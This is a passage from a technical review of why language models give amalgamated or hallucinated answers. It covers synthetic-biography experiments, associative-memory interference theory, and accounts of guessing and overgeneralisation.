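Several research groups have varied one of these factors in synthetic biographies, which are short texts about invented people with randomly assigned attributes, such as birthplace and employer. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a rule linked surnames to attributes while keeping every person equally common. They invented 20,000 people with six attributes each and trained models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters on half of them, using 50 texts per person. With probability ρ, a person received the value tied to their surname, much as names ending in "-kov" often go with Russian birthplaces. Otherwise, the value was random.

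As ρ rose, the models more often gave confident false answers that followed the surname rule. The researchers had trained them to reply "I don't know" when asked about unfamiliar people, but they did this less often when the rule was strong. So a rule with many supporting cases is enough to produce false answers, even when no individual in the data is better known than another.

The models' accuracy on known people also fell, and larger models did no better. The rule overwriting the facts can't explain this drop. At a ρ of 0.9, the surname's usual value is correct for at least 90 percent of people, so a model that always gave it would score well on any attribute tied to surnames. The training to refuse is a more likely cause. The unknown people's names followed the same distribution as the known people's, and a model that can't tell the two groups apart may reply "I don't know" to questions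 about both. The experiment therefore gives good evidence about unknown people, but much weaker evidence that a rule displaces facts the model was taught.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, instead varied how often biographies were repeated. They divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups of 100 and sampled the groups by a power law with an exponent of 1.5, which makes the most common group about a thousand times as frequent as the rarest. The biographies made up one percent of the training text, and ordinary web pages the rest. Each attribute was independent of the name and of the other attributes, so no rule could predict it.

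Even so, the models learned about the people who appeared often but missed those who appeared rarely. Gu and colleagues located a threshold by checking the groups from most to least frequent until accuracy fell below 80 percent. In related runs, they found that a fact's share of the training text matters as well as its count. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing about 320,000 people when their biographies formed 20 percent of its training text, even after training on each biography about 3,000 times. With a larger model and four times as many people, accuracy rose from near zero to about 80 percent when the biographies' share of the text increased from 30 to 40 percent.

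One explanation is that the model has limited capacity. A small model lowers its overall error most by using its capacity for what occurs most often, which leaves none for facts below the threshold. One test discarded some of the biographies so that the model saw the rest more often. Keeping a quarter of the biographies raised accuracy from near zero to 23.5 percent, and keeping half raised it to 37.5 percent.

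This suggests another explanation for the results of Zhang and colleagues. If each ratio had its own training set, as their description implies, the rare statement made up about 9 percent of the data at 10:1 and 1 percent at 100:1. The model may have failed to learn it because its share shrank, regardless of what the other statements were about. The model would then have given the frequent answer only because it had not learned the rare one. Limited capacity is very unlikely to be the reason, since a model with 7 billion parameters has ample room for a few hundred invented events, but a small share could still slow learning in other ways. One test would be to add unrelated text to the 10:1 set until the rare statement made up 1 percent of that set too. If R stayed at its original 10:1 level, dilution would not be the cause.

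Gu and colleagues measured only whether an answer was right. Their results show that imbalance can prevent a model from learning a rare fact, but not that a more common person's attribute replaces it.

Unequal repetition can also help. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small networks of 44 million parameters on invented people with unique names. They varied the imbalance from none, with every person equally common, to a steep distribution in which the second most common person appears half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. The networks first learned how common each attribute value was overall. They then stopped improving for a long stretch, during which they gave values in line with those overall frequencies, and learned facts about particular people only afterward.

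Moderate imbalance shortened the middle stretch of training. Repeated exposure to a few people seems to have helped the networks develop a general method for looking people up, which they could then use for everyone else. After that, imbalance slowed learning, because the remaining progress depended on how quickly the networks learned about the rarest people. When training was short or there were very many people, the networks learned more in total from an unequal distribution than from an equal one. The best results came from training on a small group first and on everybody later.

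Zucchet and colleagues also tested the networks on people who were not in the training data. The networks began giving confident wrong answers about these strangers at the same time as they began answering correctly about known people, though they were less confident about the strangers. A network gives a stranger the common values until it learns to look people up, after which it gives attributes that at least look specific to one person. The researchers measured the size of the errors but not their source, so their data can't show whether a stranger received the attributes of a known person with a similar name.

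*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison in Language Models* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses real names. The researchers trained models of 163 million parameters on web text and asked them questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. France appears about three times as often as Brazil in the source corpus, but Brazil has about fifteen times the area. To find out what the models relied on, the researchers predicted each choice from three things: which country the model had seen more often, which one the question named first, and which one is larger.

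Early in training, the models tended to choose the country they had seen more often, a tendency that peaked at step 200 and had mostly disappeared by step 1,000. Chan and colleagues then selected the web text so that all countries occurred about equally often, and the tendency became much weaker. When they also balanced the practice questions mixed into the training text, it almost disappeared, and the models learned to compare areas sooner. These results are direct evidence that repeating a name makes a model favour it.

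The early preference looks more like a general preference for familiar names than something learned for this task, because it was just as strong in models that saw no practice questions. Models that did see them might have learned to use frequency as a clue to size, since countries that people mention more tend to be larger (correlation 0.62).

The models' bias toward the more frequent country weakened with training, but even late in training they were more accurate when that country was the right answer. Chan and colleagues found the same order of stages in OLMo-2 models of up to 32 billion parameters, though not every stage appeared in every task. However, their question supplies both names, so the model only has to choose one. To give an amalgamated answer, a model has to produce an attribute of an entity that the question never mentions.

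None of these experiments compares a rare name that resembles one famous name with a rare name that doesn't. The surnames in the work by Wang and colleagues come closest, but they link a stranger to a family of people who tend to share an attribute, not to a single well-known person. The experiments therefore don't cover cases like the Kaplan answer, which involves one famous title and a similar but lesser-known one. The networks that Zucchet and colleagues trained would be large enough for a first test.

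## How could one stored fact leak into the recall of another?

According to the crosstalk explanation, a network stores many facts in the same weights, and facts with similar keys interfere with one another during recall. The simplest system that behaves this way is a linear associative memory, which Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson each described in 1972. It is far simpler than a language model, but in it we can calculate exactly when a popular fact displaces a rare one.

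### A memory with two facts

The memory represents everything as vectors, which are lists of numbers. Each fact has a key, which stands for the question, and a value, which stands for the answer. The overlap of two vectors is their dot product, which is found by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results. For vectors of length one, the overlap is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular.

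To store a fact, the memory multiplies its value *v* by its transposed key *k*ᵀ. This gives a grid of numbers, or matrix. The memory scales each grid by a strength *s* and adds them all together:

W = s₁v₁k₁ᵀ + s₂v₂k₂ᵀ + …

To recall a fact, it multiplies W by the key of the question, *q*:

Wq = s₁(k₁·q)v₁ + s₂(k₂·q)v₂ + …

The memory returns every stored value, multiplied by its strength and by the overlap between its key and the question. If the values are perpendicular and have length one, each product is the score of the corresponding answer, and the memory gives the answer with the highest score.

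Of the two invented Elenas, Marovic is popular and was born in Lisbon, while Marovec is rare and was born in Oslo. Suppose the memory stores Marovic's birthplace with a strength of 10 and Marovec's with a strength of 1. When the question is about Marovec, Oslo scores 1 because her key overlaps perfectly with itself. Lisbon scores 10 times the overlap between the two keys. If that overlap is 0.15, Lisbon scores 1.5 and the memory gives the wrong answer. If it is 0.05, Lisbon scores only 0.5 and the memory correctly gives Oslo.

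In general, the popular answer wins when the overlap is greater than 1/P, where P is the ratio of the popular fact's strength to the rare fact's. The rare answer doesn't replace the popular one here, because a question about Marovic gives Lisbon a score of 10 and Oslo at most 0.15. The rare fact is still in the memory when the wrong answer wins, so subtracting Marovic's term from W would make Oslo the winning answer again.

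The strengths come from training. *Learning Associative Memories with Gradient Descent* (Cabannes, Şimşek and Bietti, 2024) shows that early in training, W is roughly a sum in which each fact's strength is proportional to its frequency. At that stage, P is the imbalance ratio.

A language model turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. With an overlap of 0.15, Lisbon gets a probability of 62 percent on the question about Marovec and almost 100 percent on the one about Marovic, so the relative hallucination rate R is about 0.62. With an overlap of 0.05, R is 0.38. With no overlap, R is still 0.27 because Oslo's score of 1 is too low to rule out Lisbon, so an R above zero doesn't prove that anything has leaked.

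The values may overlap too, since Lisbon and Oslo are both European capitals. With only two facts, this overlap narrows the gap between the scores but never changes which answer scores higher, whereas with three facts it can. *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories* (Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti, 2023) gives an example in which the third fact has a key similar to the question's and a value similar to the wrong answer, so its leakage adds to the wrong answer's score.

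### Why keys overlap

Some overlap between keys is useful because questions like "Where was Elena Marovec born?" and "What is Marovec's birthplace?" should lead to the same answer. If a reworded question has an overlap of 0.9 with the stored key, the right answer keeps 90 percent of its score. Abdulla, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) point out in *TANSAR* that the correlation between keys that lets a memory handle paraphrases also causes crosstalk. A memory with perpendicular keys for every wording would avoid leakage, but it would have to learn each wording separately.

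Keys can also overlap because all the questions share wording. Suppose the phrase "born in" gives every pair of birthplace keys an overlap of 0.01. The memory holds a thousand people born in Lisbon and ten born in Oslo, including Marovec, each stored with a strength of 1. A question about Marovec's birthplace then gives Lisbon a score of 10 and Oslo about 1.1. The memory returns the most common birthplace, even though no person in it is better known than any other.

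That is how a popularity prior would behave. In this model, a prior and a borrowed attribute are both forms of leakage, but the prior comes from a small overlap with everyone, while the borrowed attribute comes from a large overlap with a particular neighbour. When people say that one fact interferes with another, they usually mean only the borrowed attribute.

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, analysed how a simplified attention model learns facts made of a subject, a relation and an answer. They proved that the model passes through what they call a "hallucination" stage, in which it ignores the subject and gives each answer the probability it has for that relation across all subjects. Zucchet and colleagues trained networks on invented biographies and found a similar stage before the networks learned about individual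 people.

A third source of overlap is the limited number of dimensions. A space with *d* dimensions has only *d* mutually perpendicular directions, so if a network represents more than *d* things, some of them must overlap. Researchers call this superposition. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied it in a small network that compresses a list of features and then reconstructs it. With weak superposition, the network represented the most frequent features without overlap and dropped the rest, while with strong superposition it represented all of them, with overlaps. A rare fact would therefore be missing under weak superposition, and present but subject to interference under strong superposition.

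Liu and colleagues found signs of strong superposition in four families of open language models. The average error in their small network fell in proportion to 1/*d*, as the geometry of overlapping vectors predicts. The language models came close, with a fitted exponent of 0.91 instead of 1. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cautions that these measurements concern the output head, the last layer, which turns the internal representation into token scores. They don't show what limits the rest of the network.

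Lack of room in a network forces only a small overlap between vectors. For 50,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama-2-7B, the formula that Liu and colleagues use guarantees only that some pair overlaps by at least 0.015. In the two-fact memory, an overlap of that size causes an error only if the popular fact is more than about 65 times as strong as the rare one. Similar names or titles could produce much larger overlaps, so similarity is a more likely cause than lack of room when a single popular fact displaces a rare one.

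### The noise floor

Small overlaps matter more when there are many of them. Two random vectors of length one in *d* dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√*d*, which is 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. The overlap is as likely to be negative as positive, so the leaks partly cancel. If *n* facts of strength 1 have the same wrong answer, their combined leak has a typical size of

√(*n*/*d*).

For 1,000 people born in London, that is 0.49. For 10,000 it is 1.56, and London would outscore Oslo on the question about Marovec roughly a quarter of the time. Popular facts add a disproportionate amount of noise because each fact's strength is squared before it is added to the total, so one fact with a strength of 10 adds as much as a hundred facts with a strength of 1.

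The memory can recall a rare fact only if the fact's signal rises above this noise floor. Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti proved a version of this for random keys. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the memory loses a fact if *d* times its squared strength is less than the sum of the squared strengths behind the strongest answer. Setting strengths by frequency therefore works badly for rare facts. In one of their calculations, the second most common fact is a quarter as frequent as the first, the third a ninth as frequent, and so on. With frequency-based strengths, multiplying the number of dimensions by sixteen only halves the error rate. If the memory instead stores about as many of the most common facts as it has dimensions, all at equal strength, the same increase cuts the error rate to a sixteenth.

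The floor is much lower when every fact has its own answer. The leaks then don't accumulate in one answer, and a wrong answer gains only from values that happen to resemble it. The combined noise has a typical size of about √N/*d* for N facts, so the memory can hold a number of facts close to *d*² instead of *d*. Nichani and colleagues proved that the simple sum achieves this, up to logarithmic factors. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, found the exact limit for the best possible W in very large memories:

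N log N = *d*²/2.

With 4,096 dimensions, that is roughly 600,000 facts. A classic Hopfield network of the same size holds only about 570, mostly because it has to reproduce whole patterns, while the linear memory only has to give the right answer a higher score than any other. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) also makes this point.

Giorlandino and colleagues also explain how the best W outperforms the simple sum. In the simple sum, the scores of the right answers vary widely, so some are far higher than necessary and others are too low. The best W raises each right answer just above the highest score that its competitors are likely to reach. In a memory near its limit, many right answers would then score only slightly above their competitors, and a small disturbance could change the answer.

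Unlike the wrong answer in the Marovec error, a wrong answer caused by the noise floor has no special tie to the person in the question. The leak comes from random facts, most often ones whose answer is very common. *Predictable Confabulations* uses the noise floor to motivate a formula for how recall depends on model size and topic frequency. The paper did not measure interference, so it presents the noise floor as an assumption that fits its data.

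### What training can correct

The memory described so far just adds facts together. Training a language model instead changes its weights to reduce the error when it gives a wrong answer. This can remove the leakage altogether.

Let *c* be the overlap of the two keys, and write *p* for the popular fact and *r* for the rare one. Subtract from the rare key the part that it shares with the popular key, and rescale the result:

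k_r* = (k_r − c·k_p)/(1 − c²)

This corrected key has an overlap of 1 with Marovec's key and 0 with Marovic's. The popular key, corrected in the same way, has the reverse overlaps. If W uses the corrected keys instead of the originals, a question about Marovec returns only Oslo, and a question about Marovic returns only Lisbon. The frequencies don't appear in the formula. The method works for any number of facts as long as the keys are linearly independent, meaning that no key is a combination of the others. This requires at least as many dimensions as facts.

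Repetition alone can produce this correction. *Repeated sequential learning increases memory capacity via effective decorrelation* (2019) describes a recurrent network whose connections gradually cancelled the correlations between the patterns it was learning.

Cabannes, Şimşek and Bietti followed the correction in a two-fact memory trained with cross-entropy, the usual error measure for language models. Call the lead of the right answer over the wrong one its margin, *m*. The margin of the rare fact changes in proportion to

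f_r/(1 + e^(m_r)) − c·f_p/(1 + e^(m_p)),

where f_p and f_r are the frequencies of the two facts. Both margins start at zero, so the rare fact's margin falls at first if *c* times f_p is greater than f_r. That is the condition from the simple sum, an overlap above 1/P. The researchers describe the popular fact as "erasing" the rare one at this stage. But as the popular fact's margin grows, its denominator grows too, and the second term shrinks towards zero. The rare fact then recovers, and the memory ends up answering both questions correctly.

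In this model, frequency can decide the answer only if training stops too early, the memory must hold more than it has room for, or the keys are nearly identical.

### How long the correction takes

The speed of the correction is easiest to calculate with squared error, the squared distance between the memory's output and the right value, weighted by how often each fact occurs. What follows is a calculation about the two-fact model, not a finding about language models. Write e_p = v_p − Wk_p for the remaining error on the popular fact and e_r = v_r − Wk_r for the error on the rare one. If training takes small steps that reduce the total error, then

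de_p/dt = −f_p·e_p − c·f_r·e_r

de_r/dt = −c·f_p·e_p − f_r·e_r

Errors that follow these equations shrink at two rates, one fast and one slow. The rates add up to f_p + f_r, and their product is f_p·f_r(1 − c²). If the popular fact is far more frequent, the fast rate is close to f_p. Dividing the product by f_p gives the slow rate:

slow rate ≈ f_r(1 − c²)

In the fast phase, the memory learns Marovic's birthplace. In the slow phase, it has to learn Marovec's birthplace without disturbing Marovic's, so it can use only the part of Marovec's key that is perpendicular to Marovic's key. The squared length of that part is 1 − c².

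After the fast phase, a question about Marovec gives Lisbon a score of *c* and Oslo a score near zero. Oslo overtakes Lisbon once the slow rate multiplied by the time exceeds ln(1 + *c*). The table shows how many times the rare fact must appear for this to happen, assuming a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 0.1.

| Overlap of the two keys | 1 − c² | Appearances of the rare fact before the right answer wins |
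|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.98 | about 1 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | about 5 |
| 0.90 | 0.19 | about 34 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | about 350 |

Popularity has less influence here than in the simple sum. Marovic's score on the wrong question peaks at *c*, however famous she is, because training stops strengthening her fact once the memory has learned it. Extra copies of her biography also barely change the number of times the memory must be trained on Marovec's. But they make Marovec's biography a smaller share of the training text, so it takes longer to reach that number. Leakage depends mostly on how often the rare fact appears and how similar its key is to the popular fact's key.

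Adding new people with the same birthplace has a different effect. Suppose the memory has learned that *m* people were born in Lisbon, that all their keys overlap by *c* with one another and with Marovec's, and that it has not yet learned anything about Marovec. A question about her then gives Lisbon a score of

c·m/(1 − c + c·m).

With an overlap of 0.15, the score is 0.15 for one person, 0.64 for ten and 0.95 for a hundred. The shared part of the keys comes to produce the answer by itself, which is how a linear memory over-generalises. In the simple sum, however, facts about a hundred people, each stored with a strength of 1, leak exactly as much as a fact about one person stored with a strength of 100. So if training corrects errors, these two kinds of imbalance have different effects. The location experiments by Zhang and colleagues could not separate them.

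### When the correction fails

If two keys are identical, training cannot separate their answers. The W that minimizes squared error returns a blend of Lisbon and Oslo weighted by frequency. Lisbon's share is P/(P + 1), the same as in a model that ignores the distinguishing detail. In this memory, complete overshadowing means that the detail does not change the key.

Nearly identical keys cause a milder problem. The corrected key from the formula above has a length of 1/√(1 − c²), which is 1.01 for an overlap of 0.15 but about 7 for an overlap of 0.99. At the higher overlap, a small change in the question's wording could disturb the answer about seven times as much. The memory might then return a perfect answer to the training question but a wrong one to a paraphrase.

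A memory with too few dimensions for the facts it stores also makes errors, though not always on the rare facts. When Cabannes, Şimşek and Bietti trained a three-dimensional memory on five facts of unequal frequency, it favoured the most frequent. But they also found that in some cases with three facts and two dimensions, minimising the cross-entropy made the memory lose the most frequent fact.

The same imbalance in the data can also do more or less damage depending on the training algorithm. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared two methods for updating weights, Adam, which is a standard choice for language models, and the newer Muon. Muon adjusts each update so that it is equally large in every independent direction, which prevents frequent facts from dominating. In a task that required factual knowledge, both methods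 worked well for common items, but Muon learned the rare ones better.

Later training can bring the leakage back, because the correction covers only facts that were in the training data at the time. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) uses an associative memory to explain why models forget facts when they learn new ones. In its example, a model learns that the invented city Bergadena is in Greece, and the update also pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece. The size of that push is how strongly the update favours Greece multiplied by the overlap between the two cities' keys. The paper's experiments fit this account, since the model forgot more after fine-tuning when the keys of the new places had overlapped more with those of real cities beforehand. In the example, a fact about an unknown city leaks into the recall of a famous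 one, so leakage does not inherently favour popular facts. It favours them only when training has stored them more strongly or earlier.

### Memories that blend

The linear memory picks one stored answer, but other associative memories can return something they never stored. In an energy-based memory, such as a Hopfield network, each state has an energy, and recall moves downhill from the question to the nearest low point. Ideally, every stored pattern has its own low point.

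*Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy* (Hoover, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines when that fails. In a common modern version, whose recall step resembles the attention operation in language models, a setting β controls how narrow the low points are. If two stored patterns are less than 2/√β apart, they merge into one low point midway between them. The two patterns are then no longer low points themselves, so the memory can return their blend but neither of them. If no pattern is well separated from the others, recall returns roughly the average of them all.

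Hoover and colleagues also designed a memory that recalls every original exactly, yet has additional low points where the regions around the originals meet. A memory that produces a blend may therefore still hold each of the facts combined in it.

GPT-4.1's reference to Ian Goodfellow's work, with the title of one paper and the journal of the other, is a blend in a looser sense. A language model writes a reference one token at a time, so leakage could lead it to take the title from one paper and the journal from the other without any merged pattern in the network. Niimi's comparison with Hopfield networks is reasonable, but the printed reference cannot show whether the network held a merged pattern or the model mixed the details as it wrote.

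### How language models differ

Some parts of language models resemble this memory. Nearly all current models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers that move information between positions in the text and feed-forward layers that process each position separately. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) argues that transformer weight matrices behave like weighted sums of values times transposed keys when the underlying vectors are nearly perpendicular. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, following earlier research, treat the feed-forward layers and two of the matrices in each attention layer as the model's associative memory. In a model with 160 million parameters, using the Muon optimizer on only those parts gave nearly all of the improvement gained by using it throughout the attention and feed-forward layers.

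The feed-forward layers, however, are not linear. Nichani and colleagues show that a wide enough two-layer network can act as a memory that raises each overlap to a power. With the third power, an overlap of 0.15 becomes 0.003, so a popular fact with ten times the strength scores only 0.03, compared with 1 for the correct fact. But an overlap of 0.9 only falls to 0.73. Such a network would suppress the noise floor and most accidental leakage, though very similar keys would still interfere.

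The query in a transformer is also more complicated than a single key. *Birth of a Transformer* notes that a word's representation starts as the sum of a vector for the word and one for its position, and that each layer adds its output. The query for Marovec's birthplace would therefore contain traces of the rest of the prompt, which could overlap with other stored facts. A later layer might also correct an earlier layer's error or amplify it.

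Most of the theory also assumes that keys are random and fixed, but a language model learns its keys. When Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti let their memory learn its keys, it stored a hundred facts with five possible answers in only two dimensions, without errors, by giving facts with the same answer similar keys. They consider this solution unrealistic for a transformer, which has to use the same representation for several purposes. If Marovec and Marovic had the same employer but different birthplaces, similar keys would help the model recall their employer but cause errors when it recalled their birthplaces.

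## Could the model be guessing or over-generalising instead?

In the linear memory, the rare fact is still stored when the memory returns the popular answer. But a model can give an amalgamated answer without having stored the rare fact. If it never learned where Elena Marovec was born, it will still name a city when asked, and a common birthplace is a sensible guess.

### Why guessing pays

Suppose a tenth of the people in a training text were born in London, and the rest were born in equal numbers in ninety other towns. If asked where an unfamiliar person was born, a model that always answers "London" is right 10 percent of the time. A model that picks a birthplace at random, in proportion to those frequencies, is right 1.9 percent of the time, and one that replies "I don't know" is never right.

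Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that both training and testing reward such guesses. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its average error is smallest when its probabilities match the frequencies in the data. For a person it knows nothing about, that means giving London 10 percent and each town 1 percent.

They prove a lower bound on the resulting errors for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If a model is well calibrated, meaning its probabilities match how often things turn out to be true, its error rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. The proof builds on Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations seen only once indicates how much remains unseen. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20 percent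 of birthdays wrong.

This bound concerns how often a model errs and doesn't predict whose attribute it gives. The theorem assumes that every possible answer is equally likely, which is roughly true of birthdays. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates. Guesses lean towards popular answers only when some answers are much more common than others, as with cities and authors.

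Later training could teach a model to say when it doesn't know, but most tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know", so any guess with a chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy on this test than GPT-5-mini, but it gets more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors.

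The 2026 experiments also suggest that guessing for marks isn't the whole explanation. The researchers told four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, how answers would be scored. Under one rule, equivalent to gaining one point for a right answer and losing three for a wrong one, a model should answer only if it is more than 75 percent sure. All four scored below zero, so fewer than 75 percent of the answers they gave were right. Either they followed the instruction poorly or they were overconfident in false answers, and guessing for marks doesn't explain that overconfidence.

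Still, models often seem to have nothing stored about the rarest subjects. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* compares three groups of subjects that differ in popularity. In the least popular group, 94 percent of answers were errors without a learned association to the subject, and 1 percent were errors with one. In the most popular group, the figures were 34 and 14 percent.

*PhantomBench* (2026) reports that models treat invented concepts much as they treat rare ones. A model can't have stored a fact about something that doesn't exist, so fluent false answers don't require a suppressed fact. Leakage doesn't require one either, because when a question contains a name that a linear memory has never stored, the memory returns only what leaks from other names.

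### A weak cue and a strong prior

A model can also guess when it has learned a little about the rare entity. Bayes' rule gives the odds between two answers once the name is taken into account:

P(Lisbon | name)/P(Oslo | name) = [P(Lisbon)/P(Oslo)] × [P(name | Lisbon)/P(name | Oslo)]

Suppose that twenty times as many people in the training text were born in Lisbon as in Oslo. Suppose also that the model has learned a weak link between Marovec and Oslo, so that it treats her name as four times as likely for someone born in Oslo as for someone born in Lisbon. The odds are then 20 × 1/4, or five to one in favour of Lisbon. If these are the only two candidates, Lisbon gets 83 percent of the probability. Without the name it would get 95 percent, so the name lowers Lisbon's share, but not enough to change the answer. If the name favoured Oslo by a factor of 100 instead of 4, Oslo would get 83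 percent.

The model answers Lisbon here because Lisbon is a common birthplace. The calculation doesn't involve a famous Elena Marovic, and Lisbon would be just as likely an answer if the best-known person born there were Tobias Quent. Lisbon is also a reasonable guess, because if the model's probabilities are accurate, five out of six people with an equally weak cue were born there. Marovec is among the one in six who were born elsewhere.

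The calculation doesn't explain why the cue is weak. Someone who had read one reliable sentence saying that Marovec was born in Oslo would hardly need a prior. Zucchet and colleagues' experiments with small networks suggest one possible reason. Early in training, the networks attended little to the person's name when predicting an attribute. Their attention to it grew during the long stretch in which they gave common values. When the researchers gave a new network a trained network's attention patterns, that stretch disappeared. A network that doesn't attend to the name gives the same answers with or without it, which meets the definition of overshadowing even though no competing fact has suppressed a stored one.

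Marovec's name could also be a weak cue because her key is nearly identical to Marovic's. Bayes' rule would then describe the answer correctly, but crosstalk would be the cause.

### Agreement between gradients

Zhang and colleagues base their case for over-generalisation partly on gradients. For each training example, the gradient shows how much, and in which direction, changing each weight would alter the error. If most examples push a weight the same way, training strengthens whatever those examples have in common. The gradient signal-to-noise ratio measures this agreement. For one weight, it is the square of the average gradient divided by the variance of the gradient across examples. In their 2024 experiments, this ratio and the hallucination rate rose together as the researchers increased the imbalance or the length of the shared text.

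The ratio would rise with imbalance under any explanation, however. Suppose that each Dubai statement pushes a weight one unit towards "Dubai" and each Istanbul statement pushes it one unit the other way. With P Dubai statements for every Istanbul statement, the signal-to-noise ratio is

(P − 1)²/(4P),

which is about 2 at 10:1 and 24.5 at 100:1. The gradients agree more because the data are more uniform. Crosstalk and guessing also predict more errors as the imbalance grows, so the correlation doesn't favour over-generalisation over either of them.

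The researchers also varied weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks the weights slightly at every training step to discourage memorising. Models trained with stronger decay hallucinated more. This is better evidence than the correlation, because the training statements stayed the same. But a linear memory needs larger weights to separate two similar keys, so weight decay would also preserve leakage between them. It could also keep the model from learning the rare statement at all, leaving it to guess.

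Zhang and colleagues treat gradient agreement as a measure of generalisation. Asking the model about new events would measure it more directly. A model that has learned "events happen in Dubai" should answer "Dubai" for an event it has never seen about as readily as for Majorette's move. That result would count against leakage from a single similar event, but not against guessing, since a model that guesses the most common location would also answer "Dubai".

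### What the generalisation bound covers

The same researchers derive a mathematical limit on the error, which they restate in the 2025 paper. Leaving out constants, it has the form

error on new frequent statements ≲ training error + 2μC + √(log(1/δ)/(2m)).

The left side is the model's expected error on statements from the same source as the frequent ones. The training error is its error on the frequent statements it has seen. C is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions available to the model could fit random labels. A larger C raises the limit because, if a model can fit anything, a low training error is little evidence that it will do well on new cases.

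The factor μ measures how much the error can change when the model's output scores change. In the derivation, μ shrinks as the shared text gets longer and as the model becomes more confident in the correct frequent answer. The last term allows for the possibility that the sample is unrepresentative. In this term, m is the number of frequent statements and δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails. With δ at 5 percent, the term falls from 0.39 for ten statements to 0.12 for a hundred.

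More frequent statements and longer shared text therefore lower the limit. Zhang and colleagues interpret a lower limit as better generalisation. They note that hallucination also rises under these two conditions, and conclude that the model over-generalises.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the bound, because the derivation holds the number of rare statements fixed and limits only the error on the frequent ones. A model would satisfy the bound whether it answered every Dubai and Istanbul question correctly or answered "Dubai" to all of them. The theory would need another premise, linking success on the frequent statements to failure on the rare ones, to predict errors on the rare set.

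A falling upper limit on the error doesn't show that the error falls, either. And the limit applies to new questions, whereas the experiments mostly tested models on the same questions they were trained on.

Another problem is that the part of the derivation about length assumes the model's probabilities approach the frequencies in the data late in training, so a false answer's probability approaches zero. If that were also true of the rare statements, the model would get them right and there would be no hallucination to explain.

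Over-generalisation is still a plausible explanation for the results of the location experiments, but the support for it comes more from how their training sets are built than from the bound.

### A theorem about shortcuts

Hu and colleagues offer a theory that does compare the wrong answer with the right one. In their latent key-task model, a prompt contains cues, and each cue can call up a task, meaning a relation or procedure to apply. They call these cues "keys", which are different from the internal keys used to look up a fact in an associative memory.

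One of Hu and colleagues' examples is a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The short distance suggests walking, but the right answer is "drive", since the car has to be there. They suggest that many models answer "walk" because their training text so often links short distances with walking.

The theorem compares this shortcut with the correct path:

P(shortcut answer)/P(correct answer) ≳ (F_s/F_c) × (q_s/q_c)

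F_s is how often the shortcut's cue and the task appear together in the training data, and F_c is how often the correct cue and the task do. q_s and q_c are the probabilities that the shortcut and correct paths give to their own answers. If F_s is nine times F_c, and q_s and q_c are equal, the wrong answer is about nine times as likely as the right one.

Hu and colleagues reach this result by assuming that the prompt leaves only two candidates and does not change the odds between them. In the Marovec example, this means setting the strength of the cue to one, so the odds of the answers equal the prior odds. Much of the conclusion comes from this assumption. The failure to be explained is that a decisive detail, such as "car wash", has too little effect, and the assumption gives it no effect on the choice between the paths. The proof also drops a factor made up of training frequencies because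 it is bounded and doesn't depend on the prompt. The frequency ratio is therefore only approximate even under the assumptions.

The researchers intend the main assumption for two candidates that rarely appear together in training text, so that the model has had no chance to learn how context should decide between them. The assumption can fail if the candidates have often appeared together, because the model can then use the prompt to choose and may avoid the error. This leads to the testable prediction that models should confuse two scientists less often if many training documents discuss both. It is less clear why the model needs such documents. To rule out Einstein as the physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity, it only has to know that he did formulate it, and it needs no text about Enrico Fermi for that.

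An extension of the theorem relaxes the assumption by letting the prompt raise or lower the weight of each path by a factor of up to B, and it allows any number of paths. The odds in favour of the shortcuts are then at least their prior odds divided by B². With B equal to 2 and prior odds of twenty to one, the odds can't fall below five to one, the same result as for Marovec. The shortcuts therefore remain more likely whenever popularity gives them prior odds above B², the most the prompt can offset, but the theory doesn't specify what determines B. Hu and colleagues describe their evidence as behavioural because they couldn't observe these internal probabilities or the models' training frequencies.

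### The best use of a small memory

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) shows why interference, which can look like a malfunction, is hard to separate from sensible guessing in a memory with limited space.

They consider a very large set of plausible statements, of which a few, scattered at random, are facts. A memory receives the facts and must later give its confidence that a particular statement is one of them. It can treat any statement it wasn't given as false, so the task is easier than the one Kalai and colleagues analyse, in which facts missing from the training data cause the errors. The memory is scored with a logarithmic penalty, which is severe for confident errors.

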